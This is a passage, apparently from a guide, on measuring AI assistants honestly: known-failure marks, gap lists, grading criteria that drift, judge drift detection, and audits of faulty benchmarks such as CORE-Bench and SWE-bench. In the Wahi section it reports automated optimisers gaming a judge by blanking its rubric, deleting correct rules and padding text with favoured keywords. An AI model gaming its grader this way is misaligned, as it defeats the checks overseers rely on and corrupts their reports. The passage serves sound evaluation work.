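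agent-exam, a tool for testing the skills of AI agents, has a similar mark. According to agent-exam's *Concepts*, developers can label a whole task or a single check as a "known_issue", and its failure then doesn't fail the suite. If it starts to pass, agent-exam reports an "unexpected_pass", but only for information.

| How the team records the problem | Does the test run? | If the behaviour is still wrong | If the behaviour is now right |
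|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the test | no | no report | no report |
| Skips it | no | listed as skipped | listed as skipped |
| Marks it xfail | yes | listed as an expected failure | listed as an unexpected pass |
| Marks it strict xfail | yes | listed as an expected failure | the suite fails |
| Marks it known_issue in agent-exam | yes | listed as a known issue | listed as an unexpected pass |

Strict marks, which raise an alarm when a case recorded as a known failure passes, need some adjustment for language models because an assistant with a fault may still pass the case occasionally. If it passes 20% of the time, an alarm triggered by any pass in five runs would go off in 67% of checks. The team could instead raise the alarm only when at least four of the five runs pass. The assistant with the fault would then trigger it in less than 1% of checks, while one that passes 95% of the time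 would trigger it in 98%.

An expected-failure mark needs a test to attach to, so it suits behaviour that is tested and failing. A skipped placeholder is better for behaviour that nobody tests yet. pytest's example is an empty test skipped with the reason "no way of currently testing this". The skip mark is necessary because an empty test would otherwise pass.

Passing cases that detect nothing need their own label. None of agent-exam's six outcomes covers them, and in an ordinary report they look like any other pass. The refund team could give its ten fraud cases a custom label, leave them out of any count of tested behaviours, and link each label to its gap entry. In scenario, a testing framework, a known issue can similarly have an identifier that links to its bug tracker entry, as described in scenario's *Known issues*.

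Marks and alarms on holdout cases should stay with the keeper, because they would tell developers something about the cases.

### Stating gaps beside the score

People copy scores out of reports and into presentations, so a limitation on page 40 will probably not travel with the number. The team can put the main gaps in the same paragraph as the score:

> Version B passed 45 of 60 holdout cases (75%; 95% interval 64% to 86%). Ten of those passes are on fraud cases that do not test the fraud check; without those cases, the result is 35 of 50 (70%). We have no effective tests of fraud detection, the €100 approval limit, split refunds, multi-buy returns, hidden instructions or equal treatment.

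The number of cases tested matters as much as the list. Writing "5 of 5 identity checks passed" instead of the more conclusive-sounding "all identity checks passed" lets a reader work out how little the result rules out. The number matters in larger tests too. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

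METR reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks behind its time horizons would take a person 16 hours or more, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Even a model that completed all five could, by the formula above, fail 45% of similar tasks. An estimate beyond 16 hours therefore depends mostly on extending a curve fitted to shorter tasks. The suite could show which of two models handles eight-hour tasks more reliably, but not whether a model's horizon was 20 hours or 40.

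When evaluators can't supply something that a report should contain, Angulo and colleagues recommend writing down what the score doesn't support. If a system was still improving at the largest computing budget tested, the report should call its score a lower bound. If nobody controlled for a certain kind of contamination, "not controlled" is an acceptable answer. Angulo and colleagues' checking program flags any claim that contamination was controlled if the system had network access or nobody read the transcripts, because the claim is then only an assumption.

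### What current guidance asks for

Several organisations have published voluntary guidance on reporting test results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. The checklist is for model reports, also called system cards, in which AI companies describe how they tested a model. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information about biological safety tests by who should see it.

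| Guidance | What it asks evaluators to do about limits |
|---|---|
| NIST, draft AI 800-2 | qualify their claims, and consider reporting results for each item as well as totals |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | specify the scope of what they measure and acknowledge any excluded aspects |
| ISED | report uncertainty and limitations, including where results may not generalise |
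| McCaslin and colleagues | explain which threat a test is relevant to, and what results would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Frontier Model Forum | put study limitations in the public part of the report |

The entry for NIST's draft is based on the description in Princeton University's comment. NFHA wanted the draft to go further and require evaluators to document whether their chosen benchmarks can detect discrimination. Evaluators would then have had to check for false coverage.

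The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to asking for a list of gaps. In its guide, the Network asks evaluators to acknowledge the aspects they exclude, which they can't do without naming them. But this request is part of the advice on defining what to measure, and the guide doesn't cover how to interpret results. An evaluator could follow it by listing the exclusions in a planning document that readers of the score never see.

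STREAM is the most detailed of these texts. Its summary checklist has 28 questions, some of them alternatives, on matters such as the number of test items, the grading method, the exact model version and the length of time for interpreting results before release. None is about which relevant abilities the developer didn't test. A company could fully describe one test of laboratory troubleshooting without mentioning that it had no test of acquiring materials. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves. Two of its questions, on what would falsify the report's conclusions and on notable disagreements over the results, could still reveal gaps.

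None of the provisions in the table requires naming an owner, a review date or the evidence that would close a gap. They cover what readers should know when a report comes out. The refund team needs to give readers that information and also use its gap entries to get somebody to do the missing work.

### Objections to gap lists

A gap list may become a permanent excuse, because people may feel that they have dealt with a problem once they have recorded it. *Known Limitations* describes one gap as accepted debt for the current version and explains that the developer deferred the speed-check fix so that the version could ship. These decisions may have been reasonable, but the same wording could justify putting off the fixes again in the next version. Expected-failure marks carry a similar risk, since they are meant to let the suite pass despite a known fault.

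A review date helps only if something happens when it passes. The refund team could make the release check fail whenever an entry is overdue, and require somebody other than the owner to approve an extension. It could also report how long each gap has been open. For the most serious harms, the team shouldn't release on the strength of an entry alone; the interim protection should already be working. A determined manager could still extend the date every quarter, but there would be a record of who did so, whereas without the list the gap could stay open without anyone's approval.

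A second objection is that developers can see from the list what nobody will check. If their bonuses depend on the holdout score, they have a reason to neglect everything on the list. Outsiders could misuse it too. A retailer that announced on its website that it had never tested its fraud detection would encourage fraud.

Evaluators can partly answer this objection by varying the detail with the audience. The Frontier Model Forum makes study limitations public but keeps specific weaknesses of a model private. ISED likewise separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers. Where publishing the details would be dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving them to an independent third party and including that party's statement in the report. The retailer could tell the public that a person reviews some refunds, and show the fraud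 entry only to its managers and auditors.

This doesn't solve the problem with the developers, who need to know about the gaps to fix them. The keeper can reduce it by choosing a few gaps at random before each release and testing them by hand with new requests. If the keeper picks 3 of 12 each time, a gap that a developer neglects has a 25% chance of being tested at the next release and a 68% chance of being tested at least once over four releases. Even so, a list will shift some effort towards the behaviours that count in the score. Hiding the list would not prevent that, because developers who see the category results already know roughly what the holdout measures. It would mostly keep the gaps from the managers who decide whether to release the assistant.

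## How grading criteria shift after results are seen

A score also depends on what counts as a pass, and that can change after the first results are in. Suppose version B of the refund assistant passes 45 of the 60 holdout cases in March and 48 in April, although nobody has changed the assistant or the cases. The three extra passes are polite refusals that contain no apology. In March those replies failed. Any of these events could explain the change:

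| What happened | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| People learned what they want by reading replies (criteria drift) | the graders decide that a refusal doesn't need an apology | the wording of the criterion changed, or people now apply it differently |
| The judge model or its software changed (judge drift) | the provider updates the judge, and the new model is more lenient | the same replies get new verdicts under the same wording |
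| Somebody relaxed a rule to help a favoured system | a manager who wants to release B drops the apology rule | the person who proposed the change knew that B was failing because of it |

On a chart of pass rates, all of them look like an improvement from 75% to 80%. The team can narrow down the cause if it saved B's replies from March. It first regrades them with the April criteria and the April judge. If the old replies now pass 48 cases too, the grading changed and the assistant didn't. The team then regrades them with the March criteria and the April judge. If 45 cases pass, the new criteria probably caused the rise. If 48 pass, the new judge probably did.

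To find out why people changed a criterion, the team needs a record of who proposed the edit and which results that person had seen. Regrading can't show the reason, because the graders and the manager made the same edit, with the same effect on the score.

### Learning the criteria by grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers set up automatic grading. A language model suggests criteria, and the developer edits them and marks sample outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen generates several graders, some in code and some as prompts for a model judge, and keeps the one that best matches the developer's marks.

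Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. Eight kept the task that the researchers supplied, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and written a sentence about each one. Its instructions were not to extract hashtags.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of it be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule about hashtags should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant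 said.

Two people could also hold different criteria without knowing it. One participant wanted the model to ignore Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, while another wanted the name without the # sign. EvalGen produced the same code for both, a search for the # character, which matched only the second person's grades. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad, so grades from a single session can follow two different standards.

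Shankar and colleagues describe this as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully define the criteria before people have judged some outputs. They also doubt that more time would solve the problem, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. They compare this with the law, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones did not settle.

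The study is small, with one main task and less than an hour of grading per person, and the participants were new to the task. Somebody who has handled refunds for years probably has firmer views about what makes a good refusal than the participants had about entities in tweets. Still, the general claim is hard to dismiss. The retailer may require "a clear explanation" for every refusal, but nobody has to decide whether 400 words of accurate policy text is clear until the assistant gives that reply.

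The claim applies much less to criteria such as the 30-day return window and the amount due. These come from company policy and the order record, so the assistant's replies give the team no reason to reconsider them. The team can set these criteria before it runs anything.

When the participants changed "all" proper nouns to "most", they allowed more mistakes rather than adding a newly discovered requirement. They had known from the start what a proper noun was. The change could only turn fails into passes. They had no favourite system to protect, yet the standard moved towards what the model could already do, so honest learning can loosen a criterion as much as a manager's self-interest can.

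### Which outputs the graders read

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, a later study by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), tested this with ten subject experts (five dietitians and five maths teachers) and ten people who had used such services. Each participant wrote criteria for three tasks after reading only the prompt, then revised them after reading three outputs from different models. Five language models did the same.

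Before they saw any output, the experts set many of their most specific criteria, such as minimum amounts of protein and fibre for a breakfast cereal. But they also added criteria afterwards, often because an output had a fault they had not foreseen. One dietitian read weight-loss advice that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a criterion against both.

Other new criteria described what the outputs already did. None of the experts had written a criterion about visual layout before reading the outputs. After seeing answers with headings and bullet points, the dietitians added an average of 1.4 each and the teachers 1.8. The models' criteria followed the outputs even more closely and did not address what was missing. One model's criteria called for answers to explain the glycemic index, a term that a dietitian wanted them to avoid. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such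 changes are criteria drift or overfitting to the outputs, and warn that criteria a model derives from a flawed output may legitimise that output's errors.

Shifting criteria can bias a comparison between two systems. Suppose version B ends every reply with a short summary and version A doesn't. If the graders work out their criteria while reading only B's replies, they may come to expect a summary and fail A for lacking one, even though nobody wanted one before. The graders should read replies from both versions, mixed together and without labels.

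### Settling the criteria before the holdout

The Agent Skills guide makes criteria drift part of its method. It recommends that developers start with two or three prompts and a description of a good result for each, and write the pass/fail checks only after the first run, because they often don't know what "good" looks like until then.

The refund team can follow this advice on the development set, as long as the criteria stop changing before anyone scores the holdout. It could proceed like this:

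1. Before reading any replies, it writes down every criterion that follows from policy or law.
2. It runs several versions on 110 of its 140 development cases, mixes the replies, removes the version names and has people grade them.
3. Whenever a criterion changes, it regrades all the earlier replies under the new wording.
4. It grades one reply to each of the other 30 development cases. If a reply raises a question that the criteria don't settle, it revises them and repeats this check with new cases.
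5. It freezes the criteria, along with the rest of the grading setup, and only then runs the holdout.

Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers work in much the same way, often updating a marking scheme when they see common mistakes and then re-marking the earlier papers. Without the regrading in step 3, people would judge the replies they read early by a different standard from those they read late.

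The check in step 4 gives a rough idea of how complete the criteria are. If none of the 30 replies raises a new question, the team can use the formula for a run of passes to say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of similar replies would raise one. Up to six of the 60 holdout replies might still raise one. The team grades any such replies under the frozen wording, notes the problem and leaves any correction to a procedure that treats all versions alike.

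This works even if the criteria can never be complete, because comparing A and B only requires grading both by the same criteria. Each holdout case also needs its own details, such as the amount due, which someone can take from the order record without seeing any version's reply.

Freezing the criteria causes problems when the assistant changes a lot. A later version might send customers a form to fill in, which the criteria don't cover. The frozen criteria could then fail good replies or pass bad ones until the next numbered version of the holdout.

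### Telling a changed judge from a changed system

Freezing the wording of grading criteria doesn't help if the judge that applies them changes. Many teams use a language model to score the replies of a live product and investigate when the average score falls. But the score may have fallen because the provider updated the judge without announcing it, and the product may be as good as before.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the product has changed. The method uses anchors, which are fixed outputs that people have already scored. While the judge scores the product's new outputs, it also scores an anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the anchors' scores, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores for the anchors shifts, the judge has changed.

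The test for such a movement works like a series of bets. With all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap for an anchor is

g = (judge's score − human score + 1)/2

so that 0.5 means exact agreement. Let q be the average gap over all the anchors at the start. An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the judge has become stricter. After each anchor, the method multiplies the stake by

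1 + λ(q − g)

where λ, the size of the bet, depends only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, q − g averages zero, so the bet is fair and the stake has no tendency to grow. If the judge has become stricter, g tends to be below q and the stake grows. A second bettor makes the opposite bet, that the judge has become more lenient.

By Ville's inequality, a fair bettor's stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. In one of Li's experiments the judge gave five scores, such as helpfulness and correctness, so there were ten bettors. Raising an alarm when any stake reaches 100 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. Suppose a new judge scores every anchor 0.15 lower than before. With λ fixed at 1, the stake would grow by 7.5% with each anchor and reach 100 after 64 anchors.

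A similar test checks for drops in product quality. The method attributes an alarm from this test to the product, unless the anchors also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of items afterwards (the guard window). In that case, it attributes the product alarm to the judge.

Li tried this on two existing datasets with human scores, one of assistant replies and one of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The judge scored one of 200 anchors for every five items. In some runs a different Gemini model replaced the judge and gave slightly higher scores on average. In others the judge received a stricter prompt, and the guard window was 300 items. The table gives the number of runs with each verdict, out of 60.

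| What really changed | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no alarm 58, judge 2 | no alarm 58, judge 2 |
| The product | product 41, no alarm 17, judge 2 | product 56, no alarm 2, judge 2 |
| The judge (more lenient model) | judge 60 | judge 50, no alarm 10 |
| The judge (stricter prompt) | judge 57, product 3 | judge 60 |
| The product and the judge (stricter prompt) | judge 53, product 7 | judge 60 |

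The stricter prompt was the harder test because the product monitor reacts only to falling scores. A more lenient judge could hardly have caused a false alarm about the product.

These results also depend on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the product monitor usually raised an alarm long before the anchors did. With a large artificial change in the judge and a guard window of 50 items, the method then wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant replies and 58 of 60 on summaries.

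For comparison, Li repeated an ordinary significance test on the same anchor scores, at the 5% level, after every new score. When nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs on assistant replies and 67% of those on summaries. The repeated testing problem described earlier therefore also applies to tests of the judge.

When both alarms sound together, the method always attributes the change to the judge, so a real fall in quality can go unnoticed until somebody has checked the judge and reset the baseline. The method also relies on the human scores staying valid. If people have since changed their criteria, the anchors' scores still reflect the old ones, and a judge that correctly applies the new criteria will disagree with those scores and appear to have drifted. The refund team therefore has to grade its anchors again whenever it changes a criterion.

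A team that runs its holdout only occasionally can use a simpler version. Suppose the refund team keeps 50 development replies with human verdicts and has the judge grade them before each comparison. Before one comparison, the judge changes its verdict on eight of them, seven from fail to pass. If the changes were random, a split at least this lopsided would occur 7% of the time. That is a good reason to regrade the saved holdout replies of A and B before comparing them with a new version, though it doesn't prove that the judge has changed.

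### Judges that don't follow the written criterion

Even a judge that never changes may not apply the criterion as written. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which clinicians wrote the grading criteria. They took 1,000 conversations with replies from Gemma and LLaMA, and had another model rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged each reply against both the original and the reversed criteria.

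If the judge had followed the criteria, its verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped for only 16.8% of Gemma's replies and 32.2% of LLaMA's. In a companion test, the researchers kept the criterion and reversed the reply. The judge responded as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

The first two figures probably overstate the problem. A reply can correctly fail both a criterion and its reversed version. If one version requires the reply to recommend seeing a doctor and the other requires it to advise against that, a reply that never mentions doctors should fail both. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been unclear even though Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand. All the verdicts came from one small judge, and a stronger one might do much better.

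Still, the experiment suggests that a rubric's text may not describe how the judge grades. A team might tighten a criterion, record the edit and report stricter grading when hardly any verdicts have changed. It might also freeze a good rubric that has little effect on the judge's verdicts.

The refund team can test its own judge by having it grade 20 development replies twice, first under "the reply gives a reason for the refusal" and then under "the reply does not give a reason for the refusal". The second criterion is the strict negation of the first, so every verdict should flip. After each edit to the rubric, the team can also regrade some saved replies and check that the edit changed the verdicts it was meant to change and no others.

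### When an optimiser works against a faulty grader

Grading mistakes do more harm when a person or program keeps changing the system to raise its score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running programs that automatically rewrite prompts, mostly for reviewing contracts. It is one author's account of production work, based on test suites of 9 to 100 cases and a single family of models, with no public data or code. It is useful evidence that certain failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

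In one early prototype, a judge model rated software from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any of the expected ratings, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder prompt as the best one. The problem went unnoticed until a person audited the result.

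If a judge's scores are too high, a default score of 3 for unreadable output can be more accurate than the judge. Suppose the reference scores for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives 4, 4 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.33, while giving all three programs the default would have an average error of 0.67. Nobody had thought of the default as part of the grading. A team can avoid this problem by reporting unreadable output as a grading error, not as a score.

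In another incident, the software that turned reviewers' comments into labels marked a contract as compliant unless it found a particular piece of text. One contract lacked legally required tax clauses, and the software labelled it compliant even though the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. The assistant correctly reported the missing clauses and lost credit for it. The optimiser then deleted the rules about tax clauses from the assistant's prompt, which raised the score but made the assistant worse. Without an optimiser, the wrong label would only have made the score wrong on that one case.

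An optimiser can also find weaknesses in a grader that nobody has pointed out. One of Wahi's judges favoured explanations containing certain keywords. The optimiser added a standard introduction full of those words to every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the assistant found problems no more accurately than before.

Wahi also rewrote the software judge's rubric four times, but exact agreement with the reference scores did not rise above the initial 46.3%. Asking for the reasons before the rating, with the same rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. That gain amounts to only three of the 54 code directories, and people had scored just 15 of the 54. The result was clearer for a judge prompt tuned on a subset of 15, which agreed exactly with 80% of the reference scores there but only 51.9% on the full set. A team that tunes its judge against human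 verdicts needs to hold back some of those verdicts, just as it does when tuning the assistant.

PROCTOR, the system that Wahi now uses, divides the work so that no component both proposes and applies a change. One model diagnoses the failures and another drafts a change to the prompt. Fixed rules then check the draft for problems such as too many edits or a changed output format. A third model also reviews the draft, but it can't overrule a rejection under the fixed rules. If the draft passes both checks, a coordinating program applies it, reruns the tests and keeps the change only if the pass rate on the optimised cases hasn't fallen.

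On the largest suite, PROCTOR optimised the prompt on 81 cases and held back 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 and 10.5 points on the 19. Wahi thinks such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence, and calls this the only result in the report that supports a claim about new cases. But the held-out gain is only two more passes out of 19. Even if only two results changed, both would be gains one time in four by chance alone. The similarity of the gains is also weak evidence, because one more or one fewer held-out pass would have made the second gain 15.8 or 5.3 points. The result is encouraging, but it can't rule out a much smaller improvement. Wahi's other holdouts had only four to eight cases, and suites with fewer than 20 cases had none.

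Wahi acknowledges that dividing the roles has limits. The reviewing model is itself a language-model judge, and it reads only the text of a change, not its effects. In about 50 rounds, PROCTOR's automatic checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of them, and those six lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The drafting model also gets up to three attempts, with the objections to its earlier drafts in memory, so it may learn to get changes approved without improving the prompt.

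Separate roles also can't make up for a wrong label. When the optimiser deleted the tax rules, the measured pass rate went up, so PROCTOR's final check would have kept the change. The fixed rules don't test whether a label is right, and the reviewing model would have been given a draft that seemed to fix a real failure. Somebody had to compare the label with what the reviewer had written to catch the error.

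## Correcting a grader without favouring the result

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the benchmark's hardest level rose from 42% to 95% in just over a week, although the model had not changed. Anthropic presents this as a warning about faulty grading. The grader rejected 96.12 because it required 96.124991…, some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks gave slightly different results on every run.

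*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's creators, gives a fuller account. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had run the model with Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, instead of the more restrictive software the benchmark team used. That change alone raised the score from 42% to 78% under the old grading. Correcting the grading and removing one task added the rest, so the new software accounts for about two thirds of the gain.

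The main grading fault was in how the team set the range of accepted answers. They had run each task three times by hand and calculated the range from those runs. When all three runs gave the same result, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as an error. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks and accepted them all. They also removed a task that needed a dataset no longer online. The score rose from 35 of 45 tasks to 42 of 44. This is only seven more correct answers, so one of the eight may already have counted as correct.

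Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%. Opus 4.5 often reached a correct answer by a slightly different route from the one the team expected, and only a capable agent does that often enough to expose the problem. A team that refused to correct its grader would therefore underrate its best systems most.

However, the team checked only Opus 4.5's answers by hand. Its score is the only hand-checked one among the 49 entries on the public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also running in Claude Code, has an automatic score of 62%. That is 33 points below Opus 4.5's hand-checked score of 95%, but only 16 points below its automatic score. Some of Sonnet 4.5's 17 failures may be on the same faulty tasks. The correction also affected a decision, because the team had planned to open a second, private test set once an agent passed 80%. Opus 4.5's automatic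 score was just short of that threshold, but its hand-checked score was well above it.

A grader may also reject a good solution that its designers did not think of. Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking case in τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. The airline did not allow changes to basic economy tickets, so the grader counted only a refusal as correct. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025), the model first upgraded the ticket to a class that allowed changes and then changed the flights. The policy permitted both steps, so there is a good case for accepting the solution, though an airline might answer that it never meant to allow changes by that route. Because Anthropic made the model, someone with no stake in the score should decide whether the solution counts.

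Some grading faults favour one system over another. In a few of METR's time-horizon tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. As Anthropic points out, models that followed the instructions scored worse than models that ignored them and kept going.

### What happens when people check only the failures

People usually find grading mistakes by reading failures, because a failure by a good system looks suspicious. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of coding agents that rebuild defunct software, lists 28 faults in the researchers' own tests. Of these, 24 caused correct work to fail and two let incorrect work pass. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. The imbalance may partly reflect how they searched, since a wrongful pass gives people little reason to check the test.

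The bias from reviewing only failures is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of outputs that are really correct, a the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The observed pass rate is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose p is 60%, a is 10% and b is 15%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the grader gives these verdicts:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
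|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Wrong outputs | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| All outputs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The two kinds of mistake cancel out, so the observed pass rate is the true 60%. If reviewers now go through the 400 failures and correct the 60 wrongful ones, a falls to zero and the pass rate becomes

p + (1 − p)b = 66%

Every correction was right, but the score is now six points too high because only the failures were reviewed. Reviewing only the passes would have made the score too low, at 54%.

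Auditing only the failures can still be better than no audit. The score is off by the difference between wrongful passes and wrongful failures before the audit, and by the wrongful passes alone afterwards. The audit therefore brings the score closer to the truth if wrongful failures are more than twice as common as wrongful passes, which in this example would require the grader to reject over 20% of correct outputs. This may well have been true of CORE-Bench, where a wrong answer to a numerical question is unlikely to pass by luck. But a team that has read only failures can't know whether it is true of its own grader.

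The damage to comparisons is worse. Suppose an old and a new system are equally good and both score 60% at the rates above. If the team reviews only the new system's failures, its score rises to 66% while the old one's stays at 60%. The false gain equals pa, the share of all outputs that are correct but rejected.

Reviewing the failures of both systems removes this false gain and can also bring the measured lead closer to the true one. If one system is really 10 points better, and the grader wrongly fails 10% of correct answers (a) and wrongly passes 15% of incorrect ones (b) for both systems, the original grader shows a lead of 7.5 points, because it multiplies the true lead by 1 − a − b. After the team corrects both systems' wrongful failures, the multiplier is 1 − b and the lead is 8.5 points. Both scores are still too high because the wrongful passes remain, but the better system ranks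 higher.

However, a grader's error rates often differ between the models it grades. METR's threshold tasks penalised obedient models more, and the CORE-Bench grader probably penalised inventive ones. Suppose reviewers who do not work on the refund assistant read all 120 stored holdout replies, 60 from each version. They find that the grader wrongly failed two of version A's replies and three of version B's, and wrongly passed one of A's and four of B's.

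| What the team corrects | A's passes | B's passes | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39 | 45 | 10.0 points |
| B's wrongful failures | 39 | 48 | 15.0 points |
| Both versions' wrongful failures | 41 | 48 | 11.7 points |
| All the mistakes | 40 | 44 | 6.7 points |

A manager who wanted to release B could honestly defend each of the three corrections in the second row. The bias comes from choosing which replies to read.

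### The same dispute in medicine

Medical researchers argued about this problem in the 1990s, when DNA-based tests for chlamydia began to replace culture, which grows the bacterium from a sample. Culture misses some infections, so when the new test was positive and culture was negative, researchers often ran a third test and counted the new test as right if the third was positive. Under this method, called discrepant analysis, they did not retest samples on which the first two tests agreed.

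Suppose culture finds 80 infections among 1,000 people, and the new test detects 72 of them. The new test is also positive for 30 people whose cultures were negative, and the third test confirms infection in 20 of them.

| | Against culture alone | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (infected people the new test detects) | 72 of 80, or 90.0% | 92 of 100, or 92.0% |
| Specificity (uninfected people the new test clears) | 890 of 920, or 96.7% | 890 of 900, or 98.9% |

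Retesting could not have lowered either figure, because each confirmed sample adds one to both the top and the bottom of the first fraction and takes one from the bottom of the second. Infections that both tests missed go undetected, because nobody retests those samples. Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised the method on these grounds in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (1996). The third test was often another DNA test, which could repeat the new test's mistakes.

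Defenders of the method, including the chlamydia researcher Julius Schachter, replied that comparing a new test with culture alone is biased too. In the example, it counts 20 real infections as the new test's errors. They were right, for the same reason that a one-sided audit of a poor grader can improve a score. But this bias can be addressed without a method that depends on the new test's results. Alonzo and Pepe (1999) proposed applying the extra test to everyone who tests negative by culture, whatever the new test shows. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 guidance on diagnostic studies advises against using discrepant analysis to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

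The same remedy applies to AI graders. A team may use a better standard than its first grader, as long as it doesn't choose which outputs to recheck based on the verdicts it wants to change.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks. In each task, the model tries to fix a problem reported in an open-source Python project, and the grader runs the project's tests, which the model doesn't see, on the fix. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark.

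OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the description leaves open | 49 | 35.5% |
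| Tests check extra functions that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault confirmed | 56 | 40.6% |

In one task from the first group, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions this name, so a correct fix fails if it names the function differently. In one task from the second group, the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

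The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%). The best published score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. Faulty tests could account for a large share of these, so a further gain of a point or two would be weak evidence of better programming skill.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a model often failed. These tasks are the most likely to have tests that reject correct work, so their fault rate should be higher than that of the whole benchmark. The rate also differs between benchmarks. Among the always-failed picture questions that Yuan and colleagues checked, it was 27.8%.

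An audit of tasks that a model often fails is also poorly suited to finding wrongful passes, because those tasks seldom have tests that accept almost anything. Most tasks with such tests would be among the other 362, which the audit didn't cover. The audit is therefore good evidence that some failures were not the models' fault, but nobody can use it to calculate a corrected score.

A model can pass a task even when the tests are faulty. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software, so the model had probably learned this in training. Such tests put capable models that haven't seen the project's later history at a disadvantage to those that have.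 Accepting all valid solutions would reduce this disadvantage without lowering any model's score.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit's two stages. First, an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly faulty. Then only those 286 went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis.

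| | Agents with a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with tests too lenient, as a main or common fault | 4.1% | 9.4% |

This audit improved on the first by looking for both kinds of mistake. The filter covered attempts as well as failures, and the reviewers found tests that would pass an incomplete fix. The two reviews differed most on these tests, which suggests that reviewers find it harder to judge whether a test is too lenient than to recognise one that breaks on a missing name.

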